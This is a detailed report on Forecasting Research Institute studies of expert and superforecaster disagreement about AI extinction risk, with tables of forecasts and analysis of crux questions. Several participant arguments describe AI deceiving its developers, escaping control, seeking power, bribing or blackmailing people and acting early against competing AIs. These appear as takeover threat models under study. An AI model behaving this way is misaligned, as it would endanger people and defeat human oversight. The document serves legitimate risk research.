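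In a comment that thezvi reproduced, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that Open Philanthropy had referred the concerned experts and that none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Yudkowsky thought their case for concern left out the most convincing answers to questions such as how an AI could kill everyone. Alexander took Open Philanthropy's involvement as a sign that the experts were good. A camp with different views might have proposed different questions, but nobody has tested this.

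The definition of catastrophe drew the most detailed objection. One reader thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. The reader argued that AI systems that seized power would probably keep some humans alive and run a fast-growing economy, so neither the population nor output would collapse. Forecasting Research Institute staff replied that they had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to write rules for resolving it. They added that their advisers from the concerned side thought the narrower one covered enough.

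The researchers also asked about a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. Their limited data on this outcome suggested that using it would not greatly change which questions ranked highest. The skeptics considered it about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so they would have more to learn from each answer, but the two groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

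## Why the camps part after 2030

Most of the cruxes in the 2023 study covered only the period up to 2030. Their low scores suggested that the disagreement about 2100 came mainly from expectations about events after 2030 or from other causes. At one participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both camps about the longer run. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the camps nearly agreed on some of these questions, but their answers to another differed by centuries.

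### Powerful AI this century, dominant AI centuries apart

Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned experts. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. FRI would decide whether AI had reached that level by asking a standing panel of US economists, more than 60% of whom would have to agree.

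FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over humans as humans held over other species in 2023. The concerned camp's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider this change bad.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, Hadshar found that the superforecasters' and AI experts' median dates for "advanced AI" were only 14 years apart. The groups were different and the question had a much lower bar, but the comparison suggests that people disagree less about when capable AI will arrive than about what it will lead to.

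Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' explanations and called three of them to ask why powerful AI would take centuries to become dominant. One reason was that the last few percent of tasks might be both very important and the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Another was Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. An AI that could outthink people but not handle objects would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Two skeptics also expected limited gains from training on text, and said they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do.

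Skeptics also thought people might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. Their median probability for this outcome by 2100 was 20.4%, compared with 4% among concerned experts. The researchers call these answers preliminary and still list the long delay in skeptics' forecasts as an open question.

### Severe outcomes over a thousand years

The survey covered a much broader set of severe outcomes than existential catastrophe. These included AI causing human extinction, cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, or causing a collapse in well-being. A collapse meant people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

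| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a collapse in well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Any severe outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
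| Any severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No severe outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned camp sees a 40% chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years and the skeptics see a 30% chance. The camps are closer here than on almost any other question about harm from AI, but they expect the harm at different times. The concerned camp thinks that whether a severe outcome happens will probably be settled this century, while the skeptics think most of the danger comes later. One skeptic, James, said "My view of AI x-risk would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

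Broadening the set of outcomes and extending the deadline both reduced the ratio between the camps' forecasts, but only the longer deadline also narrowed the gap in percentage points. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned camp's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. With the broader set of outcomes and the same deadline, it was less than five times as high, but the gap grew from about 20 to 27 percentage points. With the longer deadline, the gap fell to 10 points and the ratio to 1.3.

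Comparing medians also somewhat overstates the agreement. At least three quarters of the concerned participants gave "no severe outcome" a lower probability than the median skeptic did. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median total.

One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

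### Explosive growth and what it would mean

FRI's one longer-range crux question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% among the skeptics. The highest skeptic forecast was 11.2%, below the lowest concerned forecast of 15%. Based on the medians, such growth would favor the concerned camp's forecast by more than 21 to 1, while its absence would favor the skeptics' by only about 1.7 to 1.

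Evidence about growth would do much less to show who was right about catastrophe, because participants disagreed about whether growth would be a bad sign. Across both camps, growth would make ten people more worried and eight less worried, while four wouldn't change their forecasts. The eight included six of the eleven concerned participants.

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned camp, would respond to explosive growth (more than 15%) in opposite ways. Vincent's forecast of catastrophe would double, from about 30% to 60%, because Vincent thought economically useful AI would have a lot in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella's would fall from about 10% to 1%. Stella had noticed that FRI's rules did not count anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. A later catastrophe would then require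 their methods of control to fail on newer systems, and the earlier systems to be no help in controlling the newer ones.

The split therefore comes partly from the wording. If FRI had counted all production, regardless of who controlled it, Stella would have had less reason for reassurance. But Xander, another concerned participant, had a reason that didn't depend on which production counted. Xander thought such growth would mean that AI smarter than humans existed and had not killed everyone within the year.

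The skeptics were divided too. Ash's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no connection between growth and extinction, and thought extinction would come from AI with the wrong goals. People often argue about how likely explosive growth is, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest paying more attention to what it would imply about risk.

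### Disagreement about the later steps

People's expectations may diverge mainly at later stages of AI development, which could explain both the 2022 agreement about nearer events and the low value of the 2023 cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues identify several of these later disagreements, including how quickly AI goes from powerful to dominant, what goals it develops, whether it could kill everyone and how society responds.

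The camps disagreed about how soon AI could become capable of causing extinction. Many skeptics thought that such AI would need fundamental breakthroughs and much better robots, and that businesses would then take years to adopt it. Ume, a concerned participant, thought that researchers could build it by cleverly combining existing methods if computing power kept growing. Teshi expected human-level AI to speed up research so much that far more capable systems would soon follow. Quentin doubted that AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people, or do most of the harm through computer systems.

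Gradual progress might also mean that a dangerous AI would face many others nearly as capable, as Stella pointed out in summarizing the skeptics' case. Those systems would have reason to defend the existing order if they benefited from it, whereas an AI far ahead of every rival would not face that obstacle.

The camps also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and that killing everyone would serve few of them. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow skeptics would call that high. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill at home but have never tried to eliminate from the planet. Others thought that the drawbacks of deception and violence would outweigh the benefits for an AI, or that training on human data would give it human values.

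The concerned participants thought an AI could kill people without hating them. Riley thought a system indifferent to human deaths might cause extinction by taking energy and materials, by removing people who resisted, or as a side effect of huge construction projects. Stella doubted that training on human data would give an AI human motives. A person can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal, and a model might likewise imitate people in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones. Stella also doubted that building AI with modest goals would be enough, because someone would eventually build one with unlimited goals, and the modest systems might be too restricted to stop it.

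Blake asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifespan. An FRI moderator, admitting that this was speculation, replied that the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year. People who had built one such AI might build a competitor, which would give the first AI a reason to act against them early.

Skeptics generally expected people to notice dangerous behavior and restrict or shut down the systems responsible. Teshi thought the leading laboratories were reckless and already neglected simple precautions. Zoe expected international agreement to become harder as AI became more valuable, because each country would want the best models for itself.

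If the dispute is mainly about these later steps, people could agree about AI in the 2020s and still differ enormously about 2100. Skeptics should become more worried as the forecast period gets longer, as they did in the thousand-year survey. The gap between the two groups' forecasts should also shrink when everyone assumes the same answer to a disputed step. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median forecast of extinction moved part of the way toward the AI experts'.

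The explanation fits the 2023 forecasts for 2030 less well, because the camps making them already disagreed sharply about whether METR would find dangerous abilities by then and whether developers would have to disable an AI that sought power.

### Disagreement about evidence

The camps might also disagree about AI at any stage because they trust different kinds of evidence. The skeptics tended to start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened. They reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, that people have often predicted disasters that never came, and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Blake's example of such a prediction was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. In Blake's experience, theories usually fail in practice unless they have a firm basis in something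 like mathematics.

Many concerned participants thought base rates were a poor guide to something as new as AI that surpasses humans, but they also made a historical comparison. When humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Wesley, a concerned participant, argued that different comparisons suggest very different starting points, so nobody should begin with an extremely confident forecast. The camps disagree partly about which base rate applies and partly about how much to rely on base rates at all.

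The two camps also disagree about which outcome to assume by default. Teshi described the skeptics as assuming success. They list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. The concerned camp assumes failure and multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right.

As a hypothetical example, suppose extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance. The risk is then about 0.24%. If survival instead requires five successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity has only about a 33% chance of surviving, so the risk is about 67%. None of the individual estimates is extreme, but the second risk is more than 250 times the first.

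Both calculations are valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For example, if AI has already deceived its developers and escaped their control, the next safeguard is probably more likely to fail. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the five failures as if they were independent will underestimate the risk. Assuming independence also makes the concerned camp's calculation too pessimistic if one success, such as a reliable way to control AI, makes the others more likely.

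If this explanation is right, arguments should do little to change the skeptics' minds, and demonstrations should do more. The 2023 results fit this. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the skeptics' median, but two skeptics said they would raise their forecasts to 5% if METR found dangerous capabilities, Kim from 0.02% and Gus from 0.5%. Two others wouldn't change theirs. The camps should also disagree about other dangers for which the case is mostly theoretical. In the 2022 tournament, people with higher forecasts for AI tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, although the case for nuclear danger isn't mostly theoretical.

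Each camp would learn little from the other camp's experts changing their minds, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as further evidence that the camps disagree about more than facts. They argue that people who disagreed only about facts would respond to new facts, whoever noticed them first. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the other side has misunderstood how AI develops its goals has good reason to discount that side's later opinions too, even if both sides have the same standards of evidence.

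Nobody knows why the camps reason differently. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, social incentives and personality as possible reasons. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily. These differences might mean that the skeptics were more conscientious, or that people who forecast regularly are used to this kind of work.

### Forecasts that nobody will score

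In the journal version of the 2022 results, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. Forecasters who are badly wrong about 2100 will probably never have to explain the mistake, whereas a bad forecast for 2024 will soon be obvious to everyone.

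Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues named slow feedback on accuracy as one of the main obstacles to forecasting existential risk. Two tournament findings in the journal article fit their explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This explanation predicts the pattern of extreme forecasts, but careful reasoning could also produce it. Someone who expects AI to become dominant in 2045 should give a low risk for 2030 and may give a very high one for 2100, even if they are certain that both forecasts will be checked. Someone who trusts theoretical arguments about unprecedented technology could show the same pattern, since those arguments mostly concern AI that doesn't exist yet.

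The mistake about other people's forecasts is more informative. Neither a belief in rapid later progress nor a distrust of base rates would make someone misjudge what others think. People who have looked mainly for evidence on one side might assume that others find it as convincing as they do. But the mistake could also come from spending time with colleagues who are unusually worried about AI. FRI could check predictions about other participants' forecasts during the tournament, and rewarded accurate ones. So this error occurred where feedback was available, which is some evidence against an explanation based on a lack of feedback.

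The lack of feedback should affect low forecasts too. The skeptic with the lowest forecast in the 2023 study initially gave a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, and no outcome by 2100 could show that this was a better forecast than one in a million.

Participants in both camps made points in 2023 that bear on this argument, though they were not responding to it. Wesley's warning about confident starting points implies that a forecast near zero needs as much support as a high one. Wesley also denied that the case for concern depends on a long or obscure argument, saying that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone and don't know how to control its goals. Defenders of high estimates can also note that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study and none raised them, which would be unlikely if they were only looking for confirmation.

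Blake's criticism of the concerned camp resembled the explanation in the journal article. Blake thought its members spent too much time among like-minded people, working through doom scenarios that had little to do with reality. Blake also quoted a researcher's admission that, unlike in most fields, nobody can yet check arguments about AI risk by observation or mathematics. Defenders of low estimates can therefore argue that, without such feedback, it is sensible to stay close to what has usually happened. That argument works better for a forecast of 1% than for a forecast of one in a billion, and it depends on choosing the right historical comparison.

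Participants in both camps stressed how uncertain their long-run forecasts were. Stella called one "a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus thought such forecasts were very unreliable. If the numbers are that rough, people may have failed to converge simply because the discussion gave them little reason to prefer one number to another.

### What could separate the explanations

The thousand-year survey is evidence against the simplest version of the feedback explanation, in which forecasts diverge more when they are less likely to be checked. If that were right, the camps should have been furthest apart on the longest horizon. But for the same set of severe outcomes, the gap was 27 percentage points for forecasts to 2100 and only 10 points for forecasts to 3023. Feedback may not matter much past a certain date, though, since no participant would be alive to see the result in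 either case.

The survey results fit a dispute about later steps better than a dispute about evidence, but they don't rule out the second. A skeptic who thinks the world changes slowly would also expect more danger from AI over ten centuries than over one. To tell these explanations apart, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether such people forecast more or less accurately.

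FRI could also ask both camps to assume several disputed steps at once, instead of one event at a time as in 2023. For example, forecasters could assume that by 2045 AI surpasses people at every task, including physical ones, has escaped human control, and pursues goals that conflict with human survival. If the skeptics' forecast of catastrophe then came close to the concerned camp's, the camps would mostly disagree about whether those steps will happen. If the skeptics still put the chance of catastrophe at only a few percent, the remaining gap would have to come from something else, such as how hard it is to kill everyone or how far to trust any such scenario.

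## The 2024 attempt to write better questions with conditional trees

The 2023 questions may have been worth so little because nobody had thought of the right ones. FRI was already testing a way to find better questions, and McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024. They asked AI experts which events would most change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as in the 2022 tournament. They then arranged the answers in conditional trees. A conditional tree starts with a forecast of a distant outcome, in this case extinction, and branches at each earlier event to show what the forecast would become if the event happened and if it didn't.

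### From interviews to questions

FRI interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk for about an hour each. It found the experts through its funders and its own contacts. It wanted a range of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so it chose superforecasters who had all put the chance below 10%.

Each interviewee began with their own forecast of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that forecast the most. The interviewee picked the best event, or combined several, and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, building a path of increasingly strong signs of danger. FRI had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but these dates didn't suit experts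 who expected fast progress, so it let people choose their own. Interviewees who already thought extinction likely sometimes looked for reassuring events instead.

FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Even so, interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later wished they had.

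FRI's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions, adjusting thresholds that would have made an answer too predictable. One expert had imagined AI shutting many people out of part of their lives, for example by blacklisting them, and society responding poorly. The resulting question was whether AI systems would do at least one of five things by 2030, such as keeping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.

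The final rules left out the poor response. They also left unclear whether the AI had to act against its operators' wishes, so a government that deliberately used AI to restrict travel might count.

### Filtering and rating

Eight superforecasters who had also taken part in the 2023 study spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Five FRI colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions in their place. FRI then chose 11 questions for a longer survey and added two popular ones from Metaculus. To check this selection method, FRI included two questions among the 11 from the bottom half of both groups' rankings.

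In the longer survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts from the list of candidates for the 2023 study each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated each question. FRI later asked the superforecasters about eight more popular questions and two interview questions that it had earlier filtered out.

The filter worked badly. One of the low-ranked questions, about companies letting AI make purchases by itself, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The superforecasters' quick ratings of the 2030 questions were also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with their own longer ratings two months later. FRI may therefore have thrown out better questions than it kept. The superforecasters' ratings of questions about 2050 and 2070 were much more consistent.

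### One branch of the superforecasters' tree

In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four of their top questions. Their tree starts with a 0.94% chance of extinction.

One branch of the tree combines two events. In the first, a panel of biologists agrees by 2030 that people will probably be able to make a pathogen that threatens human extinction within 70 years, and a sizable minority thinks it could cost less than $5 million. In the second, AI systems have killed more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world has done little to prevent a repeat. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen. Their forecast of extinction would rise to 6.21% if both did and fall by about half if neither did. This branch therefore accounts for nearly a fifth of all the extinction risk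 they saw.

The starting figure in the longer July 2023 survey was only 0.25%. Two of the seven had since raised their forecasts, one from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the meantime or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

### Comparison with popular questions

The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews averaged 1.2% of the maximum value of information (VOI), about nine times the average for the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due later, the interview questions averaged 11 times as much as the popular ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

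Popular questions are a low standard because forecasting sites don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction. A deliberate search ought to do better. The highest-scoring popular question, whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Questions on whether an AI would produce a full-length film or beat a chess grandmaster both scored 0.00%.

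McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to test whether a larger crowd would find their questions informative. They invited the public to forecast four of the most informative ones on Metaculus and also posted them on Manifold, though they suspected that such complicated questions would be less fun. The Manifold market *Conditional on the following events* has attracted very little trading, so its prices are a weak test of whether a crowd finds the questions informative.

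The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of the work. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find informative questions. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, asked for one crux on each that would resolve within a particular 30-day period, and measured how far the market's price moved when the crux resolved. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

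More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do better. The test measures how beliefs actually changed, whereas FRI had to ask people to predict their own reactions. But it needs an active market and questions that resolve soon, so it can't directly show which cruxes would be useful for forecasting extinction by 2100.

### What each group ranked highest

The table gives each group's average percent of maximum for the 2030 questions in the longer surveys. Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI.

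| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their savings, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Biologists expect cheap pathogens that could threaten extinction | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI becomes involved in controlling nuclear weapons | 0.68% | not asked |
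| An AI passes a long Turing test set up for a public bet (popular question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Countries or companies race to develop AI with no clear winner | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Companies let AI make many of their purchases by itself | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Both groups ranked the question about AI shutting people out first, but a single superforecaster accounts for most of its high score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of the extinction risk they saw came from cases where it does. Their answers gave the question 25% of the maximum score, compared with 1.8% from their quick answers two months earlier. Without this person, the superforecasters' average would be about 0.5%, but the interview questions would still score about six times as high as the popular ones.

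A reader of FRI's online summary of the study asked why experts would become more worried after such an incident, since it might frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that very few experts had answered and that those experts might not expect one to provoke a useful response. It also pointed out that the concerned camp in 2023 would have become less worried after two deadly AI disasters. The meaning of a "yes" would have been clearer if the question had kept the original idea of a poor response.

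The groups disagreed more about the other questions. The superforecasters ranked dangerous pathogens third and AI purchases last, while the experts ranked purchases second and pathogens near the bottom. Across all dates, the superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm. The experts also valued those questions, but put more weight on what AI could do and whether people had aligned it. The 2023 camps differed in a similar way, though many of the same people took part in both studies. With so few answers, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

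### Whether better questions change the 2023 result

These results do little to weaken the 2023 conclusion. The interview questions were much better than popular ones, but the 2023 study had already benefited from many of the experts' ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues considered experts' suggestions from this project when they looked for cruxes, and some of the questions in the two projects are very similar, including one about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

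The 2030 questions were also of little value. The experts' best one scored 1.26%, below the 2.43% for the concerned camp's best question in 2023. The superforecasters' 3.55% may not be an improvement on the skeptics' 1.15%, because the new figure is a mean, which one extreme answer can raise, and the older one is a median. McCaslin and colleagues didn't report how far the questions in their final survey would narrow the gap between the two groups.

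Changing a question can still make it more valuable, especially if the change makes the event more likely. In 2023, the skeptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 developers would try to disable a costly AI after it sought power, and the question was worth almost nothing to them. The 2024 version had a deadline of 2050 and a lower cost threshold. The superforecasters' average forecast was 38%, and the question was worth 1.59% of the maximum. It was also their most reliable question about the later dates, because its score didn't depend on one person. Some of the increase probably comes from using means instead of medians.

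As in 2023, waiting longer for answers would mainly help the people who were already worried. The experts' questions about 2050 and 2070 were worth 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for 2030. The best one, on whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070, was worth 14.71%. The superforecasters' averages were 1.5% for the later dates and 1.2% for 2030.

### Could one answer settle a large disagreement?

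When FRI announced the 2023 results, it argued that one near-term question probably couldn't settle a large disagreement, because if it could, the two sides would already disagree less. If that were always true, looking for a better question would have little point.

The argument is correct when both sides give the event the same probability. Today's gap between their forecasts is then the average of the gap after a yes and the gap after a no, weighted by the probability of each answer. One answer can narrow the gap only if the other widens it, so the gap can't shrink on average. The same is true of FRI's value of discrimination (VOD).

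If the most and least concerned participants in the 2022 tournament really gave the same probabilities for nearer events, they had no reason to expect the answers to bring their views closer together on average.

The argument fails when people agree on what an event would imply about the risk but disagree on how likely the event is. Suppose a skeptic and a concerned person would both put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if some event happened by 2030, and at 0.05% if it didn't. The skeptic gives the event a 0.14% chance and the concerned person gives it 40%. Their present forecasts of catastrophe are then about 0.12% and 20%, the same as the two camps' final medians in 2023. This gap of 20 percentage points would close by 2030 whether or not the event happened.

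FRI's argument assumes that two such people would already have settled their disagreement about the event. They may be unable to, because the event hasn't happened yet and they may have different reasons for their forecasts. The 2023 camps discussed AI for eight weeks and still disagreed sharply about whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities.

The METR question did not come close to settling their larger disagreement, because a no would lower the concerned camp's median only from 25% to about 23%. For a no to close the gap in the example, the concerned person would have to drop from 20% to 0.05%. The concerned camp expected AI to become the dominant force around 2045, so in their view most of the danger would still lie ahead if 2030 passed safely. This reason for expecting little from questions about 2030 is more specific than FRI's, and it applies less to questions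 about 2050 or 2070.

Later questions have a different problem if the two sides disagree about what the answer means. If there were still no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their forecasts of extinction by about half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this to mean there would probably be no AGI at all. In *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, Molly Hickman, who worked on both FRI studies, discusses this limit of comparing people's answers to conditional questions and notes that people often disagree because they see the world differently.

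Several answers together could change people's minds more than a single answer could. If all four events in the superforecasters' tree happened, their average forecast of extinction would rise almost elevenfold, to about 10%. That is still lower than the 17% the experts gave before any of the events had happened.

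## How the tournament's first resolved questions turned out

By mid-2025, some of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored forecasts on 38 of them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, although it assigned participants questions from a list of 59, probably because the larger count treats each deadline as a separate question.

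The main comparison is again between superforecasters and domain experts, so it doesn't show whether the people most worried about AI made more accurate forecasts than the least worried.

### Four tests of AI

The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four tests of AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column gives the likelihood ratio.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in the experts' favor |
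|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY, multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

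Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did well only by comparison, since someone who gave each outcome an 80% chance would have beaten the experts by more than the experts beat the superforecasters.

The four results are closely related. The same few years of work on language models raised the scores on all of these tests, and two of the four tests are about mathematics. If the results count as a single result, they favor the experts by only about 3 to 1, and an onlooker who began by trusting both groups equally should become about 75% confident that the experts were better at forecasting AI test scores. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1 and the onlooker's confidence would rise to 98%. The right figure is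 probably between these, and closer to the lower one.

The Olympiad result also favors the experts partly because of when FRI scored the forecasts. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for expecting a later date.

FRI also scored some other indicators of AI progress, which the averages of 9.7% and 24.6% leave out.

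### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The experts were more accurate on these AI tests, but across all the resolved questions, FRI found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this gap was not statistically significant.

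The experts' forecasts about green technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

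In both fields, the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Perhaps the AI experts understood something about their field that the superforecasters missed. Or perhaps specialists generally expect fast progress in the technology they study, and AI was the field where it happened. Two technologies are too few to tell, and FRI had classified only nine of the tournament's experts as specialists in climate, compared with 32 in AI.

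Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So skill or effort did improve scores on these questions, even though the superforecasters and experts scored nearly the same.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

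Comparing forecasters with a rule that always predicts "no change" is somewhat unfair over a short period. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten disasters a 3% chance. If those probabilities are right and the disasters are independent, there is about a 74% chance that none will happen, and the rule will then look better than the forecaster. If one did happen, the rule would do very badly. A few quiet years are therefore a poor reason to prefer the rule for questions about extinction, which matter because of what might happen once.

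Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, since people's errors partly cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the rule that extended trends. Taking the median can't correct an error that most people share, such as underestimating AI progress.

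### Short-run accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The near-term results did not show whose forecasts for 2100 deserved more trust, which FRI had hoped to learn from them. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of risk by 2100. This is the closest its summary comes to comparing participants by their concern about AI. More accurate forecasters did not consistently hold any particular view of the long-term risks. Karger had expected this when the tournament's results first came out.

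The lack of correlation is less surprising given how similar the median forecasts of the most and least concerned thirds were on most shorter-run questions. Groups that make the same forecasts get the same scores. Individuals within each group could still differ, so the similar medians didn't guarantee this result, but it partly repeats the 2022 finding. The two shouldn't count as separate evidence that near-term events are of little use for predicting 2100.

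The result weakens one argument for low estimates of AI risk, which is that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave low forecasts. So far, participants who predicted events more accurately have not been clearly less worried about AI.

### How much 38 questions could have shown

Thirty-eight questions can reveal little about which of two similarly skilled groups forecasts better. If one group's forecasts were closer to the truth than the other's on 55% of questions, it would be closer on about 21 of the 38, but a group with no advantage would do at least that well about 31% of the time. FRI would need almost 800 independent questions to detect such a small advantage reliably. With 38, it could reliably detect only a large advantage, with one group closer on nearly three-quarters of questions.

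This calculation leaves out how far off each forecast was, which FRI's scores include, so it makes the 38 questions look less informative than they are. It also treats the questions as independent, though the AI tests show that they aren't, and this makes them look more informative than they are.

FRI's 169 participants were a reasonable number for finding a correlation between accuracy and worry about AI, but many of them forecast only some of the resolved questions, so each person's score was partly luck. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, the correlation between scores and worry would be only about 0.15. That is roughly the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people, so FRI would have about an even chance of missing it, though it would probably have detected a strong link.

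The questions also covered different subjects, and someone's accuracy about carbon capture may have little to do with their judgment of AI. The AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there were few of them, and several depended on the same burst of progress.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Some concern the economic effects of AI, including the share of US output from software and information services and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. These questions are closer to the later steps on which AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts seem to disagree.

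At least one 2030 question will not show which group forecast more accurately, because superforecasters and experts both expected about two declarations of an international public health emergency with at least 10,000 deaths.

### Forecasts made in 2025

In 2025, FRI began a new series of surveys that can be used to check whether superforecasters and experts still differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, the public, and experts including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The experts on this panel, known as LEAP, are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists, so the two studies' results could differ even if nobody changed their mind.

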